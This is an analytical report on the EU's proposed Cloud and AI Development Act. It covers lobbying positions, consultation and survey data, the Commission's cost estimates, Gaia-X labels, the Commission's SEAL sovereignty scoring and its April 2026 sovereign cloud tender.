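Amendment 11 states that all other private companies may rely on a service's recognition when they assess risks or choose a supplier. They could do so without the amendment, because the register of recognised services would be public. The main benefit would be that a company could cite the recognition as evidence if a regulator asked how it had checked its provider.

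### Permits, small sites and electricity

Connect Europe supports faster permits but objects to the Commission's 12-month limit applying only in acceleration zones. The telecoms operators fear that projects elsewhere would fall behind. They also fear that a few very large companies would take most of the space in the zones because they can raise money faster than anyone else, which would strengthen the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

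This is a reasonable concern, because the safeguard against speculators would not stop a hyperscaler that actually builds.

Connect Europe's main legal request is a new definition of "cloud computing infrastructure" that would cover both data centres and edge nodes. Edge nodes are small computing sites close to the people or machines that use them. This reduces delay, which matters for uses such as controlling factory robots. The association wants the new term to replace "data centre" in the articles on acceleration zones and strategic projects.

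Connect Europe wants simpler permits, a single contact point and predictable deadlines for every data-centre and edge project in the EU. This would help, for example, an operator that wants to turn an old telephone exchange into an edge node. The building already has a network connection, but it stands in the middle of a town, far from any acceleration zone, so the operator would have no 12-month limit under the Commission's text. Connect Europe also wants the law to say that renovation counts as well as new construction.

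Faster permits would be harder to deliver everywhere than in zones, where authorities would assess sites in advance. They cannot do that for every site in a country, so a general deadline would require more staff or less thorough checks. Connect Europe's request would be more convincing if it started with conversions of existing buildings, like the telephone exchange, which usually raise fewer planning questions than a new building on open land.

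The association wants the criteria for strategic projects under Article 14 to consider whether a project increases European control and the variety of providers. None of the Commission's five criteria concerns who owns the project. The change would extend the dispute over ownership to the part of the Act that data-centre operators, including EUDCA's European and international members, have so far agreed on.

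Connect Europe is less neutral than it claims. It asks for support that is "technology- and location-neutral", but also wants edge computing to have priority over policies that concentrate capacity in zones, and public money to convert telecoms sites, which its members own. Those sites may well be good places for computing, but under a neutral rule they would compete for support on the same terms as other projects.

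Electricity is the other obstacle. Connect Europe asks for predictable grid connection times. It also asks for affordable low-carbon energy, because a data centre with a connection can still lose money if power is too expensive. The Act could do little about energy prices, which depend on taxes, fuel costs and national electricity markets.

### The draft in Parliament

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), published on 11 November, MEPs said the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete. The draft by the two co-rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on the file, was not yet generally available. heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported on 24 November that it was out, days later than expected. The draft's reference number has the prefix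 Parliament uses when committees handle a file jointly, which would explain why there are two rapporteurs.

The co-rapporteurs say they aim to balance "a robust sovereignty framework and openness towards the market". Cattan (2026) summarises the changes in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, an opinion piece dated 8 December. He supports the draft and wants the rest of Parliament to unite behind it, so his summary may emphasise the parts he likes.

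Several of the changes resemble what companies and associations had asked for. The table compares them.

| Demand | Who made it | What the co-rapporteurs propose |
|---|---|---|
| Binding sovereignty rules for critical private companies | Eurosmart; Nextcloud asked more generally to include the private sector | Mandatory requirements for private critical operators |
| A check for open-source alternatives before buying closed software | SUSE | Public authorities must justify choosing closed software |
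| Stronger rules for auditors | Eurosmart | A stronger audit framework that does not disadvantage European firms |
| Protection against large companies crowding out others | Connect Europe | Effective access for European companies to land and infrastructure |
| Better electricity grids | EUDCA and Connect Europe | National strategies must take account of verified grid capacity |
| Technical criteria instead of ownership rules | CCIA Europe, BSA and eco | A more robust sovereignty framework with fewer loopholes |

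The first row is the most important for industry. A duty to assess risks would have much less effect than Eurosmart's fixed minimum of level 3, and the row does not mean that the co-rapporteurs have adopted that minimum. Telecompaper reports that Connect Europe welcomes the general direction of the draft despite its reservations on this point. CCIA Europe had asked that any extension to private companies go through the full legislative process. Parliament and the Council would meet that request by writing the extension into the Act itself, but CCIA Europe did not want that outcome.

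The associations want better electricity grids so that they can build more, but the draft, as Cattan describes it, makes national plans for AI depend on the electricity and water available, as well as on energy and climate plans. A government with a congested grid might therefore plan for fewer data centres.

The co-rapporteurs also want "participation before designation", so local people would have a say before a government chooses an acceleration zone. They want host communities to share in the benefits and operators to be more open about their environmental impact. Consulting residents first could make the Commission's deadline for the first zones harder to meet, but residents who have no say at the start may sue later, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than a consultation.

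The Commission wants regional support centres to spread AI in line with the "AI first" principle, the idea that organisations should consider AI first when they look for a solution. In amendment 80, the co-rapporteurs would have the centres promote AI only where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to the user's needs. The principle would remain in the article on national strategies. Because the centres would give more critical advice, they would be less of a sales channel for companies that sell AI to small firms and town halls.

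The similarities in the table do not show that lobbying caused them. The Commission had already provided for a later extension to private companies, so the co-rapporteurs could have started from its text. Several groups also made overlapping demands, and Connect Europe's paper dates from the same month as the draft. Wording copied from an association's paper would be better evidence, as would the list of outside contributors that Parliament's rules require rapporteurs to attach to their reports. But the list would show only who gave them input, and the co-rapporteurs may already have agreed with it.

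Other members can still propose amendments, and the committees and then the full Parliament have to vote. Jörgen Warborn and Aura Salla already disagreed in June, so Parliament may change or drop the extension to private companies.

### The advisory committees and the Council

Two advisory bodies are also preparing opinions, which Parliament and the Council need not follow. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, was drafting its opinion in August and had brought in a youth organisation to comment. René Jansen of the Netherlands is responsible for the opinion of the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, according to the committee's *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. This opinion could matter for the acceleration zones, because local authorities often handle planning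 and deal with residents' objections. Many also buy cloud services and would have to apply the new rules with small IT departments.

In the Council, Ireland, which chairs meetings until the end of December, has produced two sets of amendments to various parts of the Act, but Cattan notes that they are not yet public. He urges Parliament not to give way to what the Council "is seemingly trying to achieve". Outsiders cannot check whether his concern is justified, or which industry demands the governments have taken up, until the amendments are published.

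Little is publicly known about what individual governments want. In the joint paper that Gaia-X welcomed in June, France and Germany accepted cooperation with trusted partners. That would be compatible with keeping Article 18, which Eurosmart wants to close at level 3. But the two governments cannot decide this alone, because the Council votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Lithuania takes over the Council's chair in January 2027 and will then be responsible for the file.

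## What consultations, surveys and cost estimates show

The press statements and position papers on the Act come from a few organisations, most of which sell technology. The Commission heard from a wider group in its 2025 public consultation, before it drafted the law. Small companies that responded supported sovereignty criteria for public buyers far more often than large companies or business associations did. The associations' public statements may therefore understate support among small firms, although only 17 small and medium-sized companies answered the questionnaire.

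### Who took part in the 2025 consultation

The consultation ran from 9 April to 3 July 2025. Participants could fill in an online questionnaire or send a position paper in response to a "call for evidence". According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), 436 responses came in, 243 to the questionnaire and 193 to the call for evidence.

EU citizens sent 33% of the responses, companies 28%, and business associations and trade unions 18%. The rest came from academic institutions (9%), civil society and consumer organisations (7%), public authorities (4%) and citizens of other countries (2%). Respondents in the EU sent 393 responses (90%), while 25 came from the United States and 10 from the United Kingdom. The largest number came from Spain (78), followed by Germany (57) and by France and Belgium (56 each). No responses came from Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia or Malta.

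A company with an EU address can have a non-EU owner. The Irish subsidiary of a US hyperscaler, for example, would presumably count as an EU respondent. Belgium's high total probably reflects the trade associations in Brussels more than Belgian companies.

The questionnaire reached some cloud customers, a group that hardly appears in the June 2026 statements. Of the 66 companies that answered, 56% used cloud, edge or AI services, 48% provided cloud, edge or telecoms services, and 45% operated data centres. Many did more than one, and the Commission does not report separately what the customers wanted. Only 13 public authorities answered. The Commission gives their share as 0.4%, but 13 of 243 respondents is about 5%.

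### What respondents supported

The table shows how many respondents in each group supported measures related to the main disputes over the Act. Where respondents rated a measure from 1 to 5, the Commission counted only a 4 or 5 as support.

| Measure | Companies | Public authorities | EU citizens | Business associations and trade unions | Civil society and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion for sovereignty, autonomy, resilience and availability | 45% | 77% | 63% | 23% | 52% |
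| Guidelines with standard criteria for buying cloud services | 50% | 85% | 61% | 20% | 55% |
| A criterion for added value and innovation in public tenders | 27% | 23% | 30% | 33% | 18% |
| Cooperation with third countries that address the risks | 45% | 69% | 40% | 70% | 27% |
| Faster approval for critical or strategic data centres | 79% | 54% | 49% | 57% | 27% |
| Less time to obtain permits and environmental authorisations | 71% | 23% | 38% | 60% | 21% |

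Overall, 45% of companies supported a sovereignty criterion, but support differed widely by company size. In the main part of the impact assessment, the European Commission puts it at 88% among small and medium-sized companies (about 15 of 17) and 31% among large ones (about 15 of 49). If a few more small and medium-sized companies had taken part, a majority of companies would have been in favour.

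The percentages appear to be shares of each whole group, so the 77% of associations not counted as supporters may include some that skipped the question rather than opposed the criterion. An association with both European and American members has a good reason not to answer.

Support for public-buying preferences is harder to measure. The closest option to the "Union added value" that the Commission later proposed was the criterion for added value and innovation. Support for it did not exceed 33% in any group, but it did not mention European origin. In the call for evidence, European companies and associations showed strong interest in "Buy EU" criteria, while global companies warned of digital protectionism. The Commission does not say how many took each side.

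Faster permits had much broader support among companies, and 97% of data-centre operators wanted faster approval for strategic projects. Only 3 of the 13 public authorities supported shortening procedures in general, perhaps because they would have to do the same work in less time.

All these respondents chose to take part, so they probably cared more about the subject than the average company. An association could also have inflated the number of replies by organising its members to send similar ones. The Commission mentions no check for this when describing its method.

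A bigger problem is that respondents could not comment on the rules now in dispute. Until early 2026, the Commission worked with a single level of sovereignty, plus exemptions. It introduced the four assurance levels only when it revised the impact assessment, so respondents in 2025 could not say whether foreign-controlled providers should qualify for level 2 but not level 3. The 70% of associations that wanted cooperation with third countries might support Article 18 as a way to admit trusted partners, or reject its conditions as too strict.

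### Positions before and after the proposal

Some organisations began lobbying long before they saw the text of the proposed act. eco (2025) sent the German parliament and digital ministry a three-page statement on the initiative on 5 June 2025, a year before it warned of political whitelists.

In March 2026, 25 chief executives convened by CISPE asked for ownership and "effective control" requirements like those of the European Defence Fund, an EU programme for defence research, according to ICLE's *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). The Commission then proposed control requirements, but by July CISPE was warning that most independent providers could not meet the Act's conditions, Lauwereys reported. A survey in March would have correctly recorded CISPE's support for strict ownership rules but would not have predicted its opinion of the Act, which depended on the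 details.

The Commission is more optimistic about supply. It estimates that 226 providers headquartered in the EU could qualify for level 3 if they chose to, and that 59 from elsewhere could reach level 1 or 2. It accepts that few European providers can currently reach level 4. CISPE and the Commission agree if CISPE was referring to level 4, but if it meant level 3, the first audits will show which of them is badly wrong.

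### The study behind the impact assessment

The European Commission also paid a group of firms led by the consultancy Technopolis for its *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026). The researchers conducted over 60 interviews, received over 250 survey replies and held workshops with over 100 participants. The study appeared on 11 August, so the organisations that responded in June could not check the research against the proposal.

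The researchers used survey answers to compare packages of measures. Overall, the results favoured the compulsory package that the European Commission chose, but national authorities appeared to prefer a voluntary one. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), however, states that public sector bodies support the compulsory package, notably its plans for sharing cloud capacity. An authority could support sharing capacity and still object to compulsory risk assessments. Few authorities answered the survey, so their preference for the voluntary package is also uncertain.

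Data on existing capacity were also weak. After an interim workshop in June 2025, the Open Markets Institute wrote that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe already had. It wanted the Act to make providers publish this information. The Technopolis group nevertheless projected a shortage of 19 gigawatts by 2036, measured by the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. Its low and high scenarios gave 12 and 23 gigawatts. The need for more data centres is plausible in all three scenarios, but the exact shortage depends on existing capacity, which participants in the study's workshop could not establish.

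### What the Commission expects the Act to cost and save

The Commission estimated costs and savings for 2027 to 2036. For most measures, it multiplied the number of organisations affected by the working days each would need and the cost of a day's work. It used 2025 prices and discounted future amounts by 3% a year, so €100 million in 2036 counts as about €77 million. The table gives ten-year totals for the Commission's preferred options.

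| Group | Costs | Savings or gains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | €7–31 million | €8–27 billion | New data centres open 14 months earlier |
| Cloud and AI computing providers | €233–484 million | €2–5.1 billion | Each provider works in 5 to 15 countries and needs only one audit per service |
| Private companies in critical sectors | €486 million–2.6 billion | No estimate | 25,600 companies each spend 20 to 110 days extending their risk assessments |
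| Public authorities | €4–18 billion | €21–61 billion | Joint purchasing grows to 20% of cloud and AI procurement and eventually saves 20–40% |

The estimated gain for data-centre operators looks too high. The Commission assumes that a project now takes 32 months from planning to opening and would take 18 under the Act. But in its consultation, 57% of operators said they needed three to five years, and 13% said five to seven. The Commission also reports that a grid connection, which the faster permits would not cover, can take three to ten years.

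The Commission also assumes an optimistic timeline. It counts effects from 2027, although elsewhere in the same document it expects the measures to take effect in early 2029.

Cloud providers would save money by replacing several national audits with one, so the savings would go mainly to companies that sell in many countries, including any hyperscalers that qualify. A provider that serves only Austrian town councils would pay for an audit and save little. The Commission says European providers were mostly national or regional when the market was growing fastest.

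The estimate for private companies works out at roughly €19,000 to €100,000 each over ten years. The proposal leaves these assessments voluntary for now, so the cost could be lower. If Parliament made them compulsory, as its co-rapporteurs want, the estimate would be a useful starting point. But it covers only the assessments, not the cost of moving to another provider, which a fixed minimum of level 3 would force on many companies.

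Public authorities would gain the most according to the estimates, but hardly any of their savings come from the rules that companies are disputing. Sharing capacity and buying jointly account for €19–49 billion, and open-source software for another €2–12 billion. Using services that an auditor has already checked would save authorities only about €2.5 million in ten years. The main benefit of the higher assurance levels is protection against foreign access and shutdowns. The Commission describes this benefit but does not estimate its monetary value, which is understandable because nobody knows how likely a shutdown is. The totals are therefore not enough to decide whether foreign-controlled providers should be excluded.

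### The cost of moving to another provider

Most of the estimated cost to public authorities comes from "porting", or moving an application from one cloud provider to another. The Commission estimates that porting costs €20,000 to €50,000 for a small application, €200,000 for a medium-sized one and €500,000 for a large one.

Its example is a national agency with 800 IT systems, 240 of which already run in the cloud. The agency's risk assessment requires it to move 72 of those 240. About 43 are small, 27 medium-sized and 2 large. Moving the medium-sized systems alone costs more than €5 million, and the whole move costs €7.3–8.6 million over five years.

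The Commission estimates a cost of €3–15 billion over three years from 2030 for all 6,400 public bodies that might have to act. Agence Europe reported €620 million to €4 billion, but that estimate is for the voluntary option, which the Commission rejected.

Even for the higher range, the Commission assumes that authorities would move only a few applications, namely all those at level 4 and about half of those that belong at level 3. If they had to move every cloud application that needs level 2, 3 or 4, its central estimate would be €86.3 billion. That is an extreme case, because many existing services could presumably qualify at level 2. But if US-owned providers failed the level 2 audit, the cost would be much closer to that figure.

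The Commission also writes that no measure obliges an authority to move an existing service and that changes can follow normal contract renewals. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal, which gives a public body at most 12 months to leave a service if its risk assessment requires a move.

### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board wanted improved

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, twice rejected the one for this Act. Its three opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026). After a meeting in January 2026, the Board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible". It found the second version, from 25 February, too optimistic about benefits and incomplete on the cost of changing providers. It also objected that arbitrary assumptions, such as the expected growth in European market share,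 appeared to drive the results.

A second negative opinion is normally final, and the department responsible then needs political guidance to continue. The Commission submitted a third version on 30 April. By then it had replaced the single sovereignty level with four, added porting costs and stopped putting a figure on the benefits of a higher European market share. The Board gave a positive opinion on 8 May, but asked for further improvements:

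- a fuller description of the award criteria in tenders and of the open-source measure;
- an explanation of how the measures on sovereignty, dependence and open source fit together;
- porting costs in the totals and in a summary table;
- a better discussion of whether the expected split of public-sector uses between the four levels is representative;
- more detail on the missing EU cybersecurity certificate.

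The Commission made changes on every point, though some were small. It says it added "a clarifying sentence" on the expected split, which it had based on discussions with only three public authorities.

It also left the cost of porting out of the totals in its main cost table and mentioned it in a note underneath. The reason given was that authorities would have this expense anyway when their contracts came up for renewal. But if an authority would otherwise have renewed with the same provider, the whole cost of moving would result from the Act.

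### What cloud customers say in surveys

Most surveys of customers come from companies that sell cloud or software services. According to OVHcloud (2026), eight in ten Dutch organisations with up to 250 employees would prefer a European cloud provider, and 68% worry about how much control non-European companies have over their data. OVHcloud published these results a week before the Commission presented the Act, and it would gain customers if these organisations acted on their preference.

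Many smaller firms do not seem to know enough to act on their concerns about where their data is stored. Startups Magazine's *European SMEs seek greater data sovereignty amid rising trust concerns* describes a survey in which 72% of small and medium-sized firms worried about having their data stored in the United States. But 57% did not know whether their provider guaranteed storage in the EU, and only 21% were considering a move.

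The figures on switching are lower than those on preference. According to the *Digital Sovereignty Study* by Tuta, which sells encrypted email in competition with American companies, 16.4% of IT decision-makers in Germany had already switched from foreign providers and 32.4% planned to. "Switched" could mean moving only one service, such as email. If a sixth of companies had moved most of their systems, European providers' market share should have started to rise, but the Commission sees no sign of this.

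Evidence on willingness to pay comes mainly from individuals. heise online's *Data protection trumps price* reports on a representative survey of German cloud users by the pollster Forsa for the German web host Strato. In that survey, 73% valued European servers and compliance with EU data protection law, and a majority said they would pay more. In an EU-wide poll cited in TechRadar's *A surprising number of them said yes*, 58% of citizens said they would switch to an EU provider even at a higher price. The choice is much easier for a person who imagines paying a little more for photo storage than for a company with hundreds of applications.

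The extra price of sovereignty may be modest. The European Commission cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that special sovereign services cost 10–30% more than ordinary ones. The Commission also found an average premium of 15% for six Amazon services in January 2026. European providers told it that sovereignty requirements should not raise their own prices. They had an interest in saying so, but confidential tender prices seen by the Commission ranged from 12% higher to 10% lower for the same level of service.

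Customers also want services that European providers may not offer. *PwC's 2025 EMEA Cloud Business Survey* (PwC Luxembourg, 2025) covered over 1,400 business and technology leaders in 26 territories across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Of the organisations surveyed, 86% called tools for AI agents decisive when choosing a provider. In the Commission's consultation, 48% of those who answered the question thought that only hyperscalers could offer AI computing services, and 3% thought European providers could. A company that prefers a European provider can therefore still buy from an American one.

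BCG's *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe’s Technology Strategy* draws on a study of companies in several European countries in April and May 2026. The companies broadly agreed that sovereignty matters but differed sharply on what it should achieve. In a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, protection against foreign data requests was the main reason for European interest in sovereign cloud services. The Act addresses that concern directly. However, customers who want this protection do not necessarily want to exclude foreign-owned providers, and might accept an American one whose safeguards worked.

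### Why estimates of the wider cost differ

The largest estimates of economic damage are for rules other than the Act. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimates that a 2023 draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme would have reduced EU GDP by between €29 billion and €610 billion a year. The draft would have kept non-European companies out of the scheme's high assurance level. The range is wide because the loss depends on how many sectors would have to follow the rules. The Act's binding rules cover only public buyers, so the upper estimate is of little use for judging the Act's economic effect.

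In an older estimate commissioned by CCIA, the consultancy Frontier Economics warns that restrictions on transferring commercial data could cost about 0.6% of EU GDP (*EU Data Act may carry significant costs for companies working across borders*). The Cloud and AI Development Act would not stop a carmaker from sending production data to its American subsidiary, so this figure does not measure the Act's cost either.

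Two other studies each estimate a possible gain of €1.2 trillion, but from different things. *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice* (Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, 2025) estimates what the EU could gain from reforms that give cloud customers more choice. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, commissioned the study. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025), produced with Google, gives the same figure for widespread use of AI. Google Cloud's *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025) uses that figure to argue for an open investment climate. The Act would cost Europe €1.2 trillion only if it prevented these gains altogether.

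A much smaller estimate from the Commission is more relevant to the dispute. The Commission expects EU cloud revenue of €320 billion in 2030, with 14% of demand coming from the public sector and 10% of that public demand needing level 3 or 4. Only EU-controlled providers could compete for this market of about €4.5 billion a year, leaving aside any exceptions under Article 18. If they charged 15% more than their foreign rivals, public buyers would pay roughly €0.7 billion extra a year, not including the cost of moving or of losing functions that European providers lack.

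The same calculation shows that the reserved market would contribute little to the Commission's target of doubling European providers' market share to 30%. Meeting that target would take an additional 15% of a €320 billion market, or €48 billion, which is more than ten times the €4.5 billion.

How quickly companies adopt AI may matter more than who supplies it. The Commission cites McKinsey estimates for 2030 that Europe would gain up to €480 billion a year if adoption is high and European providers capture most of the value. The gain would be about €375 billion if adoption is high but Europe still depends on foreign providers, and only €80–100 billion if adoption is low. Rules that gave hesitant authorities enough confidence to use AI could therefore be worth much more than the price premium, but the losses could exceed the gains from independence if rules kept useful services away from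 them.

ICLE, a US research centre, argues that the Act would encourage buyers to assign more work to the highest levels than the risks justify. A cautious official might well choose level 3 to avoid blame if data later leaked. If governments put 30% of public-sector demand at levels 3 and 4 instead of 10%, the market closed to most foreign-controlled providers would grow to about €13 billion a year, and the cost of moving would also rise.

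## What existing labels and tenders show

The cost and market estimates for the Act are forecasts, because no authority has yet graded a service under it. But other schemes already grade cloud services for their independence. Gaia-X issues its Label, the Commission used its SEAL levels to award a €180 million contract in April 2026, and France qualifies cloud providers under SecNumCloud. The operators of these schemes have set different limits on how far a European company can rely on American technology and still count as sovereign.

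### What a provider must prove for a Gaia-X Label

The Gaia-X Compliance Document, last revised in July 2026, sets out criteria on contracts, data protection, cybersecurity, portability, European control and sustainability. For each criterion and level, Gaia-X asks for either a declaration or a certification. In a declaration, the provider supplies the information itself and a clearing house's software checks that nothing is missing. For a certification, an independent body must have assessed the provider against a standard that Gaia-X recognises for that criterion, such as ISO 27001 or Germany's C5.

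| | Gaia-X Label level 1 | Gaia-X Label level 2 | Gaia-X Label level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for cloud services | 53 | 54 | 57 |
| Marked "declaration" | 53 | 19 | 17 |
| Marked "certification" | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Certification actually required at present | 0 | 32 | 30 |
| Location of customer data | Provider discloses it | Customer can choose to keep all data in the European Economic Area (EEA) | Only in the EEA |
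| Headquarters and owners | No rule | No rule | Headquarters in the EEA; no control by shareholders from outside it |

Gaia-X requires fewer certifications in practice than it lists, because a declaration is enough for a criterion until Gaia-X recognises at least two standards for it. This exception currently applies to ten criteria at Gaia-X Label level 3. Three are about energy and water, and two are about switching providers. The other five are about foreign influence: protection against foreign legal orders, the location of the headquarters, control by foreign shareholders, access by foreign subcontractors, and the ability to keep the service running independently.

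These five criteria make up most of the difference between level 2 and level 3. A customer who pays for a level 3 service to avoid foreign control may therefore be relying on the provider's own statement that there is none. Level 3 also requires independent certification for two fewer criteria than level 2.

A signed declaration still has some value. Gaia-X can mark a provider's digital key as untrusted if it learns of a false statement, and company and tax registers can confirm where the provider has its headquarters. If a provider already holds SecNumCloud, outside assessors have checked its headquarters and its ability to operate alone. But the Act's auditors would also have to look for evidence that a register entry will not usually show, such as a minority shareholder's veto or a supply contract that gives an outsider influence.

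Gaia-X has also relaxed its rules on certificates. It wanted an approved "notary" to convert each one into a signed digital file, so that the provider could not submit the wrong document. In May 2026 it suspended this requirement until at least three independent notaries are on the market. Until then, providers may submit the proof themselves, according to Gaia-X's *Criteria assessment methods*. An outside body still does the original assessment, but nobody independent has to confirm that it covers the service on offer.

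According to Gaia-X (2024), a provider applies for a label by studying the criteria, gathering evidence and submitting it for review. It can advertise the label it receives or keep it private, and must renew it when it expires. The label is a signed file that shows public buyers the service, the level, the expiry date and the version of the rules that applied. After the rules are revised, providers can normally stay on the old version for up to 12 months.

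One Gaia-X rule is stricter than the Act: a service cannot have a higher label than any of the services it is built on. CISPE warned that under the Act a European reseller could reach assurance level 3 while running everything on a US-owned company's servers. That reseller could not obtain Gaia-X Label level 3, because the US-owned company could not. The rule depends on honest disclosure, though, since the provider itself lists the services it uses.

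### Nine services and a promise of 3,000

CISPE (2025) announced in July 2025 that up to 3,000 services would be available by November of that year. Gaia-X repeated the number in its June 2026 position paper but left out the deadline, which had already passed.

The catalogue opened in November 2025 at the Gaia-X summit in Porto. According to ITdaily's *A Label for Sovereignty*, it then contained nine services at Gaia-X Label level 3, from five providers: Cloud Temple, Thésée Datacenter, Opiquad, OVHcloud and Seeweb. CISPE's secretary general, Francisco Mingorance, said there had been little time to award labels and that more companies were waiting.

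CISPE's commitment covered all three levels, so comparing nine services with 3,000 (0.3%) is unfair to it. *CDE Cataloguing* (2026), a data sheet from Cloud Data Engine, which runs the catalogue, confirms that the catalogue includes services at every level. Gaia-X gave no total in its June position paper. A total near 3,000 would have been its best argument, so the real number was probably much lower.

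CISPE's *First Gaia-X Federated Cloud Services Catalogue Demonstrated* describes an earlier catalogue with over 176 services from 13 mainly European providers. Another went live in November 2023 with over 500 services that met Gaia-X's requirements at the time, according to Outscale's *Gaia-X builds momentum with first federated cloud services catalogue* (2023). Providers have thus been willing to list services for years. The count of nine level 3 services is more relevant, because the earlier totals do not show how many services were free of foreign control.

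The conditions for joining the 2025 initiative were also easy to meet. CISPE asked a provider to declare one service that complied with at least one of seven standards, and accepted self-assessment. The seven included CISPE's principles for fair software licensing and a pact on climate-neutral data centres, neither of which concerns foreign governments, so a long list of participants would be little evidence of sovereignty.

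CISPE represents cloud providers, sits on Gaia-X's board and chairs the committee that maintains the label criteria. Gaia-X recognises several of CISPE's tools as standards for proving compliance. CISPE also operates a clearing house that checks services and has hired the company that runs the catalogue. Outside firms such as Bureau Veritas and EY CertifyPoint monitor CISPE's data protection code, which limits the conflict of interest for those criteria. But if the EU gave the label legal effect, an association of cloud providers would be involved in nearly every stage of a public assessment.

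ITdaily writes that the headquarters rule ensures level 3 providers are not subject to foreign legislation. But a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud, one of the five, to supply data for a criminal case.

### How the Commission measures sovereignty

The European Commission took a different approach when it bought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. In its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, it divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives a bidder a SEAL level from 0 to 4 for each. It rejects any bid that falls below the tender's minimum level on any objective. According to the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the overall SEAL level is the lowest of the eight, so a bidder with SEAL-4 on seven objectives and SEAL-2 on one has an overall level of SEAL-2.

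Bids that pass the minimum also receive a sovereignty score. For each of the eight objectives, the Commission divides the bidder's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight, then adds up the eight results. A bidder that earns 18 of 30 points for strategic sovereignty, which has a weight of 15%, gets 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points toward its score. The table uses the Commission's weights and two invented bidders.

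| Objective | Weight | Bidder A: share of points | A's result | Bidder B: share of points | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (owners, financing, jobs) | 15% | 60% | 9.0 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Operational | 15% | 80% | 12.0 | 70% | 10.5 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 70% | 14.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
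| Technology | 15% | 80% | 12.0 | 60% | 9.0 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Environmental | 5% | 100% | 5.0 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 75.0 | | 71.0 |

Bidder A has the higher score, although its owners and legal position leave it more exposed to a foreign government. If A reaches only SEAL-2 on the legal objective and the tender requires SEAL-3, the Commission rejects it despite its 75% score. If the tender requires only SEAL-2, A remains eligible and ranks above B for sovereignty. B could still win on the rest of its offer, because the sovereignty score is only one part of the quality mark.

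Critics attacked the formula as soon as it appeared. PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* reports that the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand called it "beyond parody", because legal independence counts for 10% and the supply chain for 20%. On this view, a US company could beat a European one through better technology and operations. The Commission explains the weights in the framework by saying that the procedure already has strong legal and security safeguards. One of these, the minimum SEAL level, makes the critics' scenario less likely. But SEAL-2 on the legal objective requires only separate legal entities and "limited exposure" to measures such as export controls, which a hyperscaler's European subsidiary might show.

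CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) objects to averaging altogether. It compares sovereign cloud services to organic food, which either meets the standard or does not. The example above partly supports this objection, since A's good environmental record helps make up for its unrelated legal exposure. The food comparison fits the Gaia-X Label less well, because that label, which CISPE promotes, has three levels. Under the Act, as with SEAL, a service would have to meet every requirement for an assurance level rather than qualify on an average.

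The Commission has not been entirely consistent about its method. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) refers to 48 criteria for the score, while the guidance has 43 questions. Nine of the 43 concern only the companies involved, and 19 apply separately to every technical layer of the service, such as storage or networking. This detail helps to uncover hidden dependencies, but the Commission acknowledges in its guidance that checking bidders' self-declarations required "significant effort". A town council with a small IT department could hardly repeat the exercise for each contract, which is a good argument for the Act's single audit that is valid everywhere.

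The Commission also concluded that SEAL-4 is not a realistic standard today, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It suggested relaxing the level, at least temporarily. The Act's level 4 would avoid this problem because it sets no requirements for where hardware comes from.

### The April 2026 tender

The Commission announced four winners on 17 April 2026. The contract is worth up to €180 million over six years, and the Commission chose several providers to avoid depending on one. Bidders needed at least SEAL-2. The Brussels Times' *Cloud sovereignty in focus as EU firms face new procurement standards* (2026) gives the level that each winner reached:

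| Winner | SEAL level |
|---|---|
| Post Telecom with OVHcloud and CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT, part of the German Schwarz Group | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway, part of the French Iliad Group | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

The dispute was about S3NS, which the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes as a joint venture between Google Cloud and Thales, a French defence and technology group. Some European cloud firms saw the award as an indirect way in for an American hyperscaler. They had argued for years that European staff and data centres do not make a service independent if an American company develops the technology.

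ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement* reports that the Commission defended its choice. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) reads the award as a signal that non-European technology can count as sovereign if its governance is strict enough. That is accurate for SEAL-2, which the Commission defines as a level with "material" non-EU dependencies. The Commission was open about S3NS's weakness, since it graded Proximus below the other three providers. But it called all four contracts "sovereign", and few people outside the industry will know the difference between SEAL-2 and SEAL-3.

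On 1 June, two days before it presented the Act, the Commission responded to what it called "many inquiries" about the tender. It explained the difference between SEAL levels and the score, and published the guidance with a calculator that other authorities can use. It did not discuss S3NS, give the winners' scores or name the losing bidders in either text. Outsiders can therefore see how the method works but cannot check how the Commission applied it to Google's technology.

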